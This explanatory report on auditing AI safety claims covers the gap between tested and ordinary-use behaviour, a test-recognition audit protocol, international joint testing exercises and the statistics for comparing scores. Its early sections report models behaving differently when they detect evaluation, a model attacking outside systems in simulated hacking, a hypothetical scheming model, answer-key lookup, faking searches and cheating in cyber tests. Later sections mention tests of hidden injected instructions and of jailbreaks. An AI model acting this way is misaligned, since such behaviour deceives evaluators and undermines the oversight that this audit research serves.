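A score can also hide a difference between tests and ordinary use. Tests are often easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave a model transcripts and asked it which came from evaluations. The model identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, and mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable.

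Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some direct evidence that models do. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. In the system card for Astra, Apollo reports that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

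Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the average score for some property in test-like conditions and P_D is the average score on the same tasks in conditions like ordinary use. If a model deceives its user in 5% of test runs and 8% of ordinary ones, its ED for deception is −3 percentage points. Each property has its own ED, so a model might have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic. The scoring rule must also treat the same answer identically in both settings. Otherwise the auditor may measure a change in the marking and mistake it for a change in the model.

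To compare properties, they suggest dividing ED by the pooled standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their typical spread) plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. They advise auditors to report the plain difference too, which officials will find easier to use.

An averaged score cannot reveal ED. For example, model A might always refuse dangerous requests in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while model B refuses half the time in both. An evaluator who draws half the samples from each setting and reports the average gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for A and ½ for B. Yet A's ED is 1 − 0 = 1, and B's is ½ − ½ = 0. More samples would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the models, so the evaluator has to report the two settings separately. A conventional benchmark is worse because all its samples come from test-like conditions, so A would score 100%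 and look far safer than B.

A negative ED for a harmful behaviour means the test understates the problem, but tests can also overstate it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.

British testers gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with what looked like an accidental internet connection. It attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and the testers don't yet know how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the 60 attacks would be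 much weaker evidence of how it would act in a real one.

ED does not depend on the model recognising a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to AISI's work on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In that work, rewording a user's message as a question or a statement shifted measured sycophancy by 24 points. A test made up only of questions would therefore mislead readers about a model whose users mostly make statements, whether or not the model recognised the test.

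### TRACE, step by step

TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), the Oxford team's protocol, uses existing tests and adds checks around them. In the earlier chat model example, suppose the auditor has already narrowed the developer's sentence to "the March version gives real help with about 2% of single requests in English".

The audit begins with the claim specification record. In this example, the property is real help with breaking into a network, less of it is safer, and the claim is a prevalence claim. For a threshold claim, the auditor would also have to set the threshold at this point.

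The auditor next checks the two sets of conditions, in what the paper calls a cue naturalness audit. The test-like set might present the 300 requests as a numbered list of bare questions, while the ordinary set might put the same requests inside conversations that start with a slow office network or a forgotten password. People who don't know which set each sample came from try to sort them, and so does a model. The auditor lists the cues that separate the sets, such as the numbering or the missing small talk. The model may be able to tell the sets apart even if the people can't, since it may pick up on features they overlook. Where customers use a product in very different ways, the auditor should build several versions of "ordinary use" and check whether the answer depends on which one is chosen. An auditor who cannot build a defensible version has to stop and mark the claim "undetermined".

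The auditor then takes stock of the available evidence, which comes in four kinds:

- The difference in behaviour between the two sets, which any outsider with ordinary access to the model can measure.
- Remarks by the model that it seems to be in a test.
- Signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, which usually require the developer's cooperation.
- The effect of removing particular cues, which an outsider can measure but at some cost.

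Behavioural evidence comes first because the claim is about behaviour. A model's written comments about being tested are easy to collect but incomplete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that try to break the model's safeguards, but the report cautions that the absence of such mentions is no evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Internal activity can reveal more. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. These signs still don't show that the model acted on the recognition.

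The fourth step, counterfactual replay, produces the estimate. The auditor runs the same 300 requests on the same model version in the ordinary conditions. Say the model gives real help in 15 cases, or 5%, compared with 2% in the test-like set. ED is then −3 points, with a rough 95% interval from −6 points to just below zero. The auditor next removes cues from the test-like set one at a time. If the rate there rises from 2% to 5% when the numbering is removed, the numbering probably made the model more careful. Because the samples are so small, the auditor would want to repeat that result before relying on it.

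In the last step the auditor rewords the claim according to its class:

| Class | When it applies | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | An existence claim, or a bound where the gap runs the right way | The claim, limited to the conditions tested |
| ED-degraded | A prevalence claim with a real gap | A weaker claim, with the direction and rough size of the gap |
| ED-inverted | A threshold claim where the gap puts ordinary use on the wrong side of the line | The test result only, with no claim about ordinary use |
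| ED-undetermined | Nobody can estimate the gap | A provisional, weaker claim, with a note of the evidence that would settle it |

The chat model's claim is degraded. The restricted version might read, "In English, the March version gave real help with 2% of single requests in test-like conditions and about 5% in conversations resembling ordinary use, and the size of the difference is uncertain." The auditor prints this version next to the developer's original sentence, with the reason for the change. The auditor also has to report how both sets were built, how much of the original test they replayed, and which of the four kinds of evidence were missing.

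Inverted claims matter most, because an ordinary reading of the test gives the wrong answer. The paper's example is a model that schemes, meaning that it secretly works against its instructions, in 5% of test runs. The developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence puts ED at −20 points, because the model schemes less when it notices a test. Rearranging the definition gives

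P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

so the claim fails by a wide margin, although the test result was only half the permitted maximum. In general, a claim that a rate is at most τ fails when ED is less than P_T − τ, which here is −5 points. If higher scores are safer, the signs reverse. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests in tests fails a promise of at least 90% in use once ED is more than +5 points.

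These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured an ED of −20 points for scheming in a real product. The arithmetic is the easy part of the audit. The paper could not complete the calculation for any of the published incidents it reworks.

The OpenAI and Apollo experiment came closest. It shows that reasoning about tests lowers the measured rate of covert behaviour, but the published report has no ceiling that an auditor could use and no replay in ordinary conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore say only that the claim is at risk of inversion. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that a question came from a web-research benchmark, found the answer key online and used it. The benchmark score is still evidence of what the model can do under those conditions, but it is a poor guide to how well the model does research for a user who has no answer key.

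### Reconstructing ordinary use

All of this depends on P_D, and ordinary use is hard to reproduce. Telling the model that it is talking to real users doesn't work well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tested this with several models, and their estimates of the probability that they were being evaluated still ranged from 15% to 55%.

Replaying real conversations works better. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

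The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed the mismatch that it suspects was the main cause. Even so, an auditor who used that simulation to check a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model when its actual rate was above the limit.

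Agents that use tools are harder still, because their actions depend on files, websites and accounts that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm that the auditor is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the tools' replies. In the Astra simulation, a judge shown one real and one simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it can't rule out suspicions that the models never wrote down.

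Another problem for institutes is that developers hold the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the true rate by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That may be accurate enough to show which problems are common, but not to test a threshold when the measured rate is close to it. WildChat is also mostly useful for chat, and an institute might learn very little from it about a banking assistant in Singapore. An institute with no better source could report the WildChat estimate with its likely error, or mark the claim undetermined and state that the developer's logs would settle it.

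Some claims will remain unsettled even with the logs. A request for help designing a weapon may look like a test even in a natural conversation, because few real users make such requests. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A million conversations without a failure would support a maximum failure rate of about three in a million, and a claim record should not state a lower one.

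## Running joint tests: what the published exercises did and found

Once a claim is specific enough to check, several institutes can test it together. Members of the Network have published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The institutes ran them to learn how shared tests go wrong, not to audit developers' claims, and in the second and third they did not reveal which model received which score. The reports are therefore very useful to anyone planning a joint test but of little use to an official who wants a verdict on a product.

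### The pilot

In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They were mainly interested in the testing itself, so they used public benchmarks that they suspected were too easy to reveal much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes weekly meetings at which the three teams compared their settings and results.

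On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, and the Singaporean and US teams had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its test setup had lowered the original score by more than six points.

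SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, produced a wider gap that debugging could not remove. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous words in an answer, was 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The US team had let the model reason before answering and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. All three scores were valid for the method used. If a developer had claimed a score of at least 80, only the US result would have supported the claim. The institutes responded by reporting the range of scores across prompting methods.

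Only the US team ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team gave it examples of reasoning in English even when the question was in another language, so some of the gap may have come from how the test was set up.

The US and UK institutes also examined two models before release that autumn, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) and NIST both use the phrase "separate but complementary tests". Separate tests let the two institutes test more in a short period of access, but the arrangement was not designed to show whether they would get the same score on the same test.

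### Ten languages and one judge

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and the Network presented a summary in Paris in February 2025. The full report, which covers the multilingual work, dates from June. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) republished it the following January as a paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who does what in these exercises, reports that the UK also ran a cybersecurity strand, using benchmarks that included one from France.

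The multilingual test used 699 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to break its rules. Members translated the prompts from English into nine languages, though they translated only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model classified each response as acceptable or not. Human annotators at the participating institutes then checked these classifications and overruled those they disagreed with.

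On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with acceptance rates of around 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

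The judge model was less reliable than those averages suggest. It disagreed with the annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often it detected the warning at the start of a response but missed the harmful information that followed. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The tested model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response, but the annotator did not.

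Japan's institute compared the judge with its own annotators on 400 responses from each model. For one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable responses, and the judge flagged 41 of them. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 90% of responses were acceptable, while the annotators accepted 80%. For the other model, the judge flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted, so all its errors on acceptability made the models look safer. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have led some of them to agree with it and made the measured disagreement too low.

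Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several responses, and some changed their minds on a second reading. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

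Some of those differences began with the translation. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's team translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired. A request to reproduce "The Waste Land" therefore no longer tested whether the model would break the law. Models also sometimes switched languages. In one Japanese test, 62% of the outputs were in English, so a score for "safety in Japanese" would partly measure the model's behavior in English.

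Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on one platform, so differences in set-up between institutes could not distort the comparison of languages. However, a fault in Singapore's set-up could have affected all ten. As a check, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different computing environments, but the main findings include no comparison of their scores with Singapore's.

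### Agents that use tools

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise as the largest that Network members had run. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a bank account or an email service. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

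The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, downloadable one 23%. An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless request, or by not managing to use the tools (an execution failure), so the smaller model did not necessarily act dangerously in the 77% it failed. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures.

On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute concluded that this was because the model was worse at following the hidden instructions and operating the translated tools in Farsi, not because it was more careful. The institute expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so a registry entry that recorded only the pass rate would be misleading. France's institute recommends reporting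 each kind of task separately. In Hindi, for example, the smaller model's overall rate of 26% combines a rate of 11% when there was a hidden instruction and 32% on the other harmless tasks.

Within the same report, the Canadian appendix gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French appendix gives it as 60%. One possible reason is that the teams differed in how they treated tasks they could not assess.

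Two judge models assessed the agents this time, and both did worse than the judge in the language exercise, although the tasks and models were too different for a strict comparison. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that they disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. They also tended to pass agents that started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators counted as partial compliance.

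In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two more models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The United States did not take part, but the testers used software from its AI institute for one of the two benchmarks.

Most settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Raising the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. When the testers removed the tool for typing commands, the agents often issued the same commands through a programming tool. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts on the easier benchmark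 and about a tenth on the harder one.

Reading the transcripts revealed faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed another puzzle every time, at least once because the test environment could not reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Better agents might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what both models can do.

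The report also contradicts itself on one of its few clear results. Its detailed analysis finds that Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The report's key findings and the UK institute's summary reverse the two models. The detailed version is almost certainly right, since several separate analyses support it. Correcting the report would not necessarily correct every page that had copied from it.

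### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in each exercise, producing 29 records. They distinguish between designing an evaluation and controlling the computers and model access it runs on. The table simplifies their coding.

| Institute | Pilot, 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
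| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role not documented | Co-led, ran models | Translation and annotation |
| Australia | Role not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Role not documented | Benchmark and annotation | New tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Role not documented | Translation and annotation | Ran models |
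| EU AI Office | Role not documented | Commented on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Role not documented | Translation and annotation | Translation and annotation |
| Kenya | Role not documented | Annotation | New tasks and annotation |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, and by the third exercise more of the other institutes ran them too. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise. Kenya's role in the design grew from annotating Kiswahili responses in the second exercise to writing ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them, in the third, about five months later. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya did not also run models.

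An institute that has only annotated another's outputs has not shown that it can repeat the test. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and responsibility for at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed a test but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

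The records don't show why the work was divided this way. Canada is a rich country with a strong research base, and it may have chosen to concentrate on languages. Kenya may also have chosen its role, or it may have lacked the computers or an invitation to do more. "None recorded" means only that no report mentions a role, and the pilot report names only its three leaders. Published accounts sometimes conflict. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science on an Australian government site, lists Japan as a co-leader of the third exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK as leaders of its strands.

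Adan and colleagues also say that automated scoring was least reliable in the languages of participants with the least control, but they accept that the records cannot prove a causal link. The pattern itself is also weaker than it looks. Singapore, which led the fraud strand, handled the Hindi analysis itself. In the earlier exercise, the judge disagreed with annotators most often in Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with a gap of more than 5%. A simpler explanation for much of the problem is that models have seen less text in some languages. One of the two judges in the third exercise officially supported only English. Putting Kenya in charge of scoring would not have improved that judge, but Kenyan staff might have rejected it sooner.

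Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The Network has since produced guidance on methods, but all its published joint results predate the current generation of models and agents.

### A procedure for the next joint test

No published exercise has tested a developer's claim, so the procedure below is inferred from what worked and what went wrong in these three. For example, the UK, Singaporean and Kenyan institutes might want to know whether the invented chat model described earlier gives beginners real help with breaking into company networks more often in Malay or Kiswahili than in English.

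Institutes planning a joint test should first agree on what they want to measure. If they want to know what a beginner would get from the model, every site should send plain requests. If they want to know the most the model can be made to reveal, every site should put similar effort into improving its prompts. The nine-point gap between the UK and US scores on the reading test shows how much this choice can matter.

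The institutes should next write a protocol and fix it before anyone sees a result. It should give the exact model version, temperature, maximum answer length, number of runs and scoring method. It should also include a rule for awkward cases, such as a warning followed by instructions, a reply in the wrong language, or gibberish. Participants in the pilot discussed registering their plans in advance and agreeing how to report negative results, and both would suit an audit. A fluent speaker should then check that each translated request keeps its meaning and makes sense locally. For instance, when Singapore's team translated Kenya's fraud tasks into Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

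The institutes' work needs some overlap. If the UK ran only English, Singapore only Malay and Kenya only Kiswahili, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the language or the site. All three could instead run the 300 English requests, with Singapore and Kenya adding their own languages. If the English results agree, a higher rate in Kiswahili is more likely to reflect the model. Annotators from each institute should also score the same 50 or so English answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. Australia, Japan and South Korea did something similar in the third exercise when they checked Singapore's English annotations.

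A small trial would catch many mistakes with little effort. Each site might run 20 requests and check that the model finishes its answers, that the software records them correctly and that the judge recognises obvious failures. For an agent, the trial should also confirm that every file and tool exists. In its summary, the UK institute recommends trying a few settings on representative tasks at this stage, and raising the token limit until extra tokens stop helping.

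The teams should then read transcripts side by side before they discuss the scores. They should include answers that the judge passed, because the Japanese annotators found all of the judge's missed failures there. They should also read transcripts from sites whose scores agree. Singapore's error in the pilot was discovered because its maths score stood out, but if all three teams had made the same error, their scores would have matched and they would have had no reason to look.

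When the teams reconcile their results, they should correct mistakes but keep legitimate differences. If Kenya's software has cut answers short, the Kenyan team should fix it and rerun the test. If two annotators disagree about whether a vague answer counts as real help, the teams should record the disagreement rather than force a consensus. Teams might look for errors only until the numbers match, so they should agree beforehand what to check at every site.

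The published result should include the original and corrected scores, the reason for each correction, the rates for each language, and any remaining disagreements. It should also say who ran the model and who only annotated, and it must name the model and its version. The Network reasonably concealed which model got which score in exercises about method, but a claim record without that information would be useless. The three English rates may still differ by a point or two, and the institutes will need a statistical test to judge whether chance could explain the gap.

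## Judging whether two audit results are comparable

Two results are comparable if a difference between them would reflect the models and not just how the institutes tested them. When two institutes have tested the same version of one model, any difference must come from chance or from the testing. An official comparing a report from London with one from Singapore has to work out which, usually without having run either test.

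### What the Network's guidance covers

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its members' first joint advice on judging comparability. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or a second model grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator is using a test somebody else built. Much of it is based on NIST AI 800-2, US CAISI's draft guide to benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, but the Network was still citing this first version in July.

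Under the Network's approach, scoring should always use the same criteria, the same rubric (a written guide to what earns which mark) and the same grader. Otherwise a comparison may show only that one grader is more generous. Prompts and settings should also match if the aim is to see how a particular prompt works with different models. They may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do.

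Suppose two institutes test the same model and score it 83 and 87 out of 100. If both were trying to measure its best performance, the scores don't contradict each other. Unless the gap is due to luck or the model cheated, the second institute found a better way to prompt it, and 87 is the better estimate of what the model can do. If both wanted to know what an ordinary user would get, there is no reason to prefer either score, and the gap shows how much the score depends on the prompt.

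The guidance excludes much of what institutes do, including safeguard testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need domain experts, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. The Network leaves agents mostly to other documents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The 300 requests in the invented chat model case are a refusal test, which the Network explicitly excludes even when it is automated. Members have therefore not yet agreed on what makes two tests comparable for some of the claims that matter most to governments.

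Interpreting results is also out of scope. The Network asks evaluators to report their uncertainty, but it doesn't explain how to decide whether results of 83 and 87 are meaningfully different. An institute that wants help with this has to go back to NIST's draft, whose third part covers analysing and reporting results.

### Settings that move a score

Elicitation can make a score too low or too high. An institute that uses only a default prompt may miss an ability the model has, while one that tries many prompts and reports the best score may overstate what the model can do. Suppose an institute tries ten prompts, each on a fresh sample of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 85% with every prompt. The best of the ten scores will average about 90% by luck alone.

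To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three groups: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. This is good advice for a large benchmark, but it leaves too few tasks for the final run of a small one. If a benchmark has 100 tasks, the final run has about 25, and a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The Network accepts that the number of tasks in each group matters more than the percentage. Two institutes that each make their own split will also report on different tasks, so they should agree on one held-back set before they start.

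Even small changes in wording can affect results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that agents often cope well with technical failures such as timeouts but can fail when the same request is worded differently.

More reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, generally raises scores and costs more. The gain varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. For agents, raising the limit on total computing has a similar effect. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference in the 2025 joint exercise, but AISI has since found that raising these limits changes measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's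 advice to always consider the computing budget when interpreting cyber results. An institute with less money may therefore find a model less dangerous than a richer institute does, even if neither has made a mistake.

A score depends on both the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. If a model solves each task 30% of the time and gets five independent attempts per task, its average score is 30%. The same answers score 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if one success in five is enough, a rule known as pass@5, and 16% if the model must succeed at least three times. The 83% figure is suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the 16% figure to a business that needs the tool to work most of the time.

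Safeguards lower a score on a test of dangerous skills, because the grader normally counts a refusal as a failure. If one institute's version refused four tasks that the other's version solved, that alone would lower its score from 87 to 83. The Network asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, why they chose that setting, and what they did to get around any refusals.

The company that hosts a model can also change how the model behaves. Hosts differ in how much text they let a model read, and some store its internal numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation). A host can set up the model incorrectly. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, answers can vary with how the host groups requests.

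The Network suggests catching badly hosted models by comparing their results on the exploratory tasks with the developer's published scores. With five tasks, this comparison will reveal only large faults. A model whose true success rate had dropped from 90% to 70% would still solve at least four of the five more than half the time. An institute that suspects a hosting problem needs a bigger check, perhaps 100 tasks run through two hosts.

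Two audits can produce different scores for identical performance because their graders make different errors. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks in both audits, and both graders accept all 80 correct answers. If one grader also wrongly accepts three of the 20 failures and the other wrongly accepts seven, the scores are 83 and 87. Using the same grader for both audits would remove this gap but not the grading errors. In the languages exercise, a shared judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable Japanese answers. The Network therefore wants evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

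Cheating by models also makes audit results harder to compare. AISI's testers found it in all of their cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer online, and one institute counts the run as a success while the other discards it, their scores will differ even if they use identical graders.

Institutes can fix some of these mismatches after the audits. If both have kept the model's full answers, they can grade both sets with the same grader, apply one rule for combining attempts, and treat cheating the same way, without further access to the model. Fixing a mismatch in prompts, effort, safeguards or host usually requires new runs, which may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn the test version.

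### Is a gap of four points real?

Suppose the two institutes have matched everything. Each draws its own random sample of 100 tasks from the same large pool, and the model again scores 83 and 87. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 4-point gap, from about −6 to +14. Zero is inside that range, so the results do not establish a difference.

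They don't show that the scores agree, either. To show agreement, the institutes must decide how large a difference would matter to them, then show that the true difference is smaller. If they choose 10 points, the whole interval has to lie between −10 and +10, and this one reaches +14. The standard equivalence test is slightly more lenient because it uses a 90% interval, but that interval runs from about −4 to +12, so it also fails. The test was too small to show whether the scores agree or differ.

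A bigger test could settle it, at a price. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 83% and 87%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each institute needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.04² ≈ 1,250 tasks.

Detecting a gap of 2 points would take roughly four times as many tasks as detecting a gap of 4 points. Showing that the scores agree to within 10 points takes fewer tasks. For an 80% chance of showing this, each audit would need about 440 tasks if the true gap is 4 points, and about 220 if there is no gap. An institute should therefore decide what it needs to show before choosing how many tasks to run.

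Sharing the tasks is often the best way to save money. If both institutes run the same 100 tasks, they can compare the results task by task:

| | Second institute: solved | Second institute: failed |
|---|---|---|
| **First institute: solved** | 81 | 2 |
| **First institute: failed** | 6 | 11 |

The totals are still 83 and 87, but the model got the same result at both institutes on 92 tasks. Only the other eight contribute to the gap. In a paired analysis, the standard error in points is

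√(6 + 2 − (6 − 2)² / 100) = 2.8

and the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5. This still doesn't establish a difference, but it does support agreement to within 10 points on tasks of this kind. The formula is only approximate with so few disagreements. At the same rate of disagreement, about 390 shared tasks would be enough to detect a 4-point gap, compared with 1,250 separate tasks for each institute.

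Pairing narrows the interval because a hard task is hard at both institutes, so differences in difficulty cancel out. An analyst who treated the shared tasks as two separate samples would lose this advantage. Pairing doesn't always help, though. The institutes could have reached 83 and 87 by disagreeing on 26 tasks, with the model solving 11 only at the first institute and 15 only at the second. The interval would then be as wide as it is without pairing. The close totals would also be misleading, because something other than difficulty would be determining which tasks the model solved.

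The disagreements may arise because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. Princeton's researchers ran each task five times and argue that evaluators should treat repetition as a basic requirement. If a model failed a task five times out of five in London and never in Singapore, the most likely cause would be a difference in set-up. If it failed two or three times in each place, chance could explain a disagreement between single runs. But repeats add no new kinds of problem, so running 100 tasks five times isn't equivalent to running 500 different tasks.

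NIST's AI 800-3, a companion paper on statistics, separates these sources of variation using generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each task is and how much each source adds to the uncertainty. In a demonstration with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It probably suits a joint exercise with several sites and repeated runs, but the table above is easier to explain to a minister when comparing two scores on one set of tasks.

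Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments have a simpler tool, the normalised-error score:

Eₙ = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually set at about two standard errors. An Eₙ between −1 and +1 means the laboratories' stated uncertainties can account for the gap. For results of 87 and 83 on separate samples, the uncertainties are about 6.7 and 7.5 points, so Eₙ is 4 / 10.1, or about 0.4.

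An institute can easily pass this check with a poor test, though officials may like a single number with a clear limit. If one institute scored the model at 72% on only 25 tasks and the other at 87% on 100, Eₙ would be about 0.8, still within the limit despite the 15-point gap. Eₙ also includes only the uncertainties that institutes state. An institute that ignored the effect of its choice of prompt would report too small a U and might fail even though its work was sound. The formula also assumes independent results, so it needs adjustment when institutes use shared tasks.

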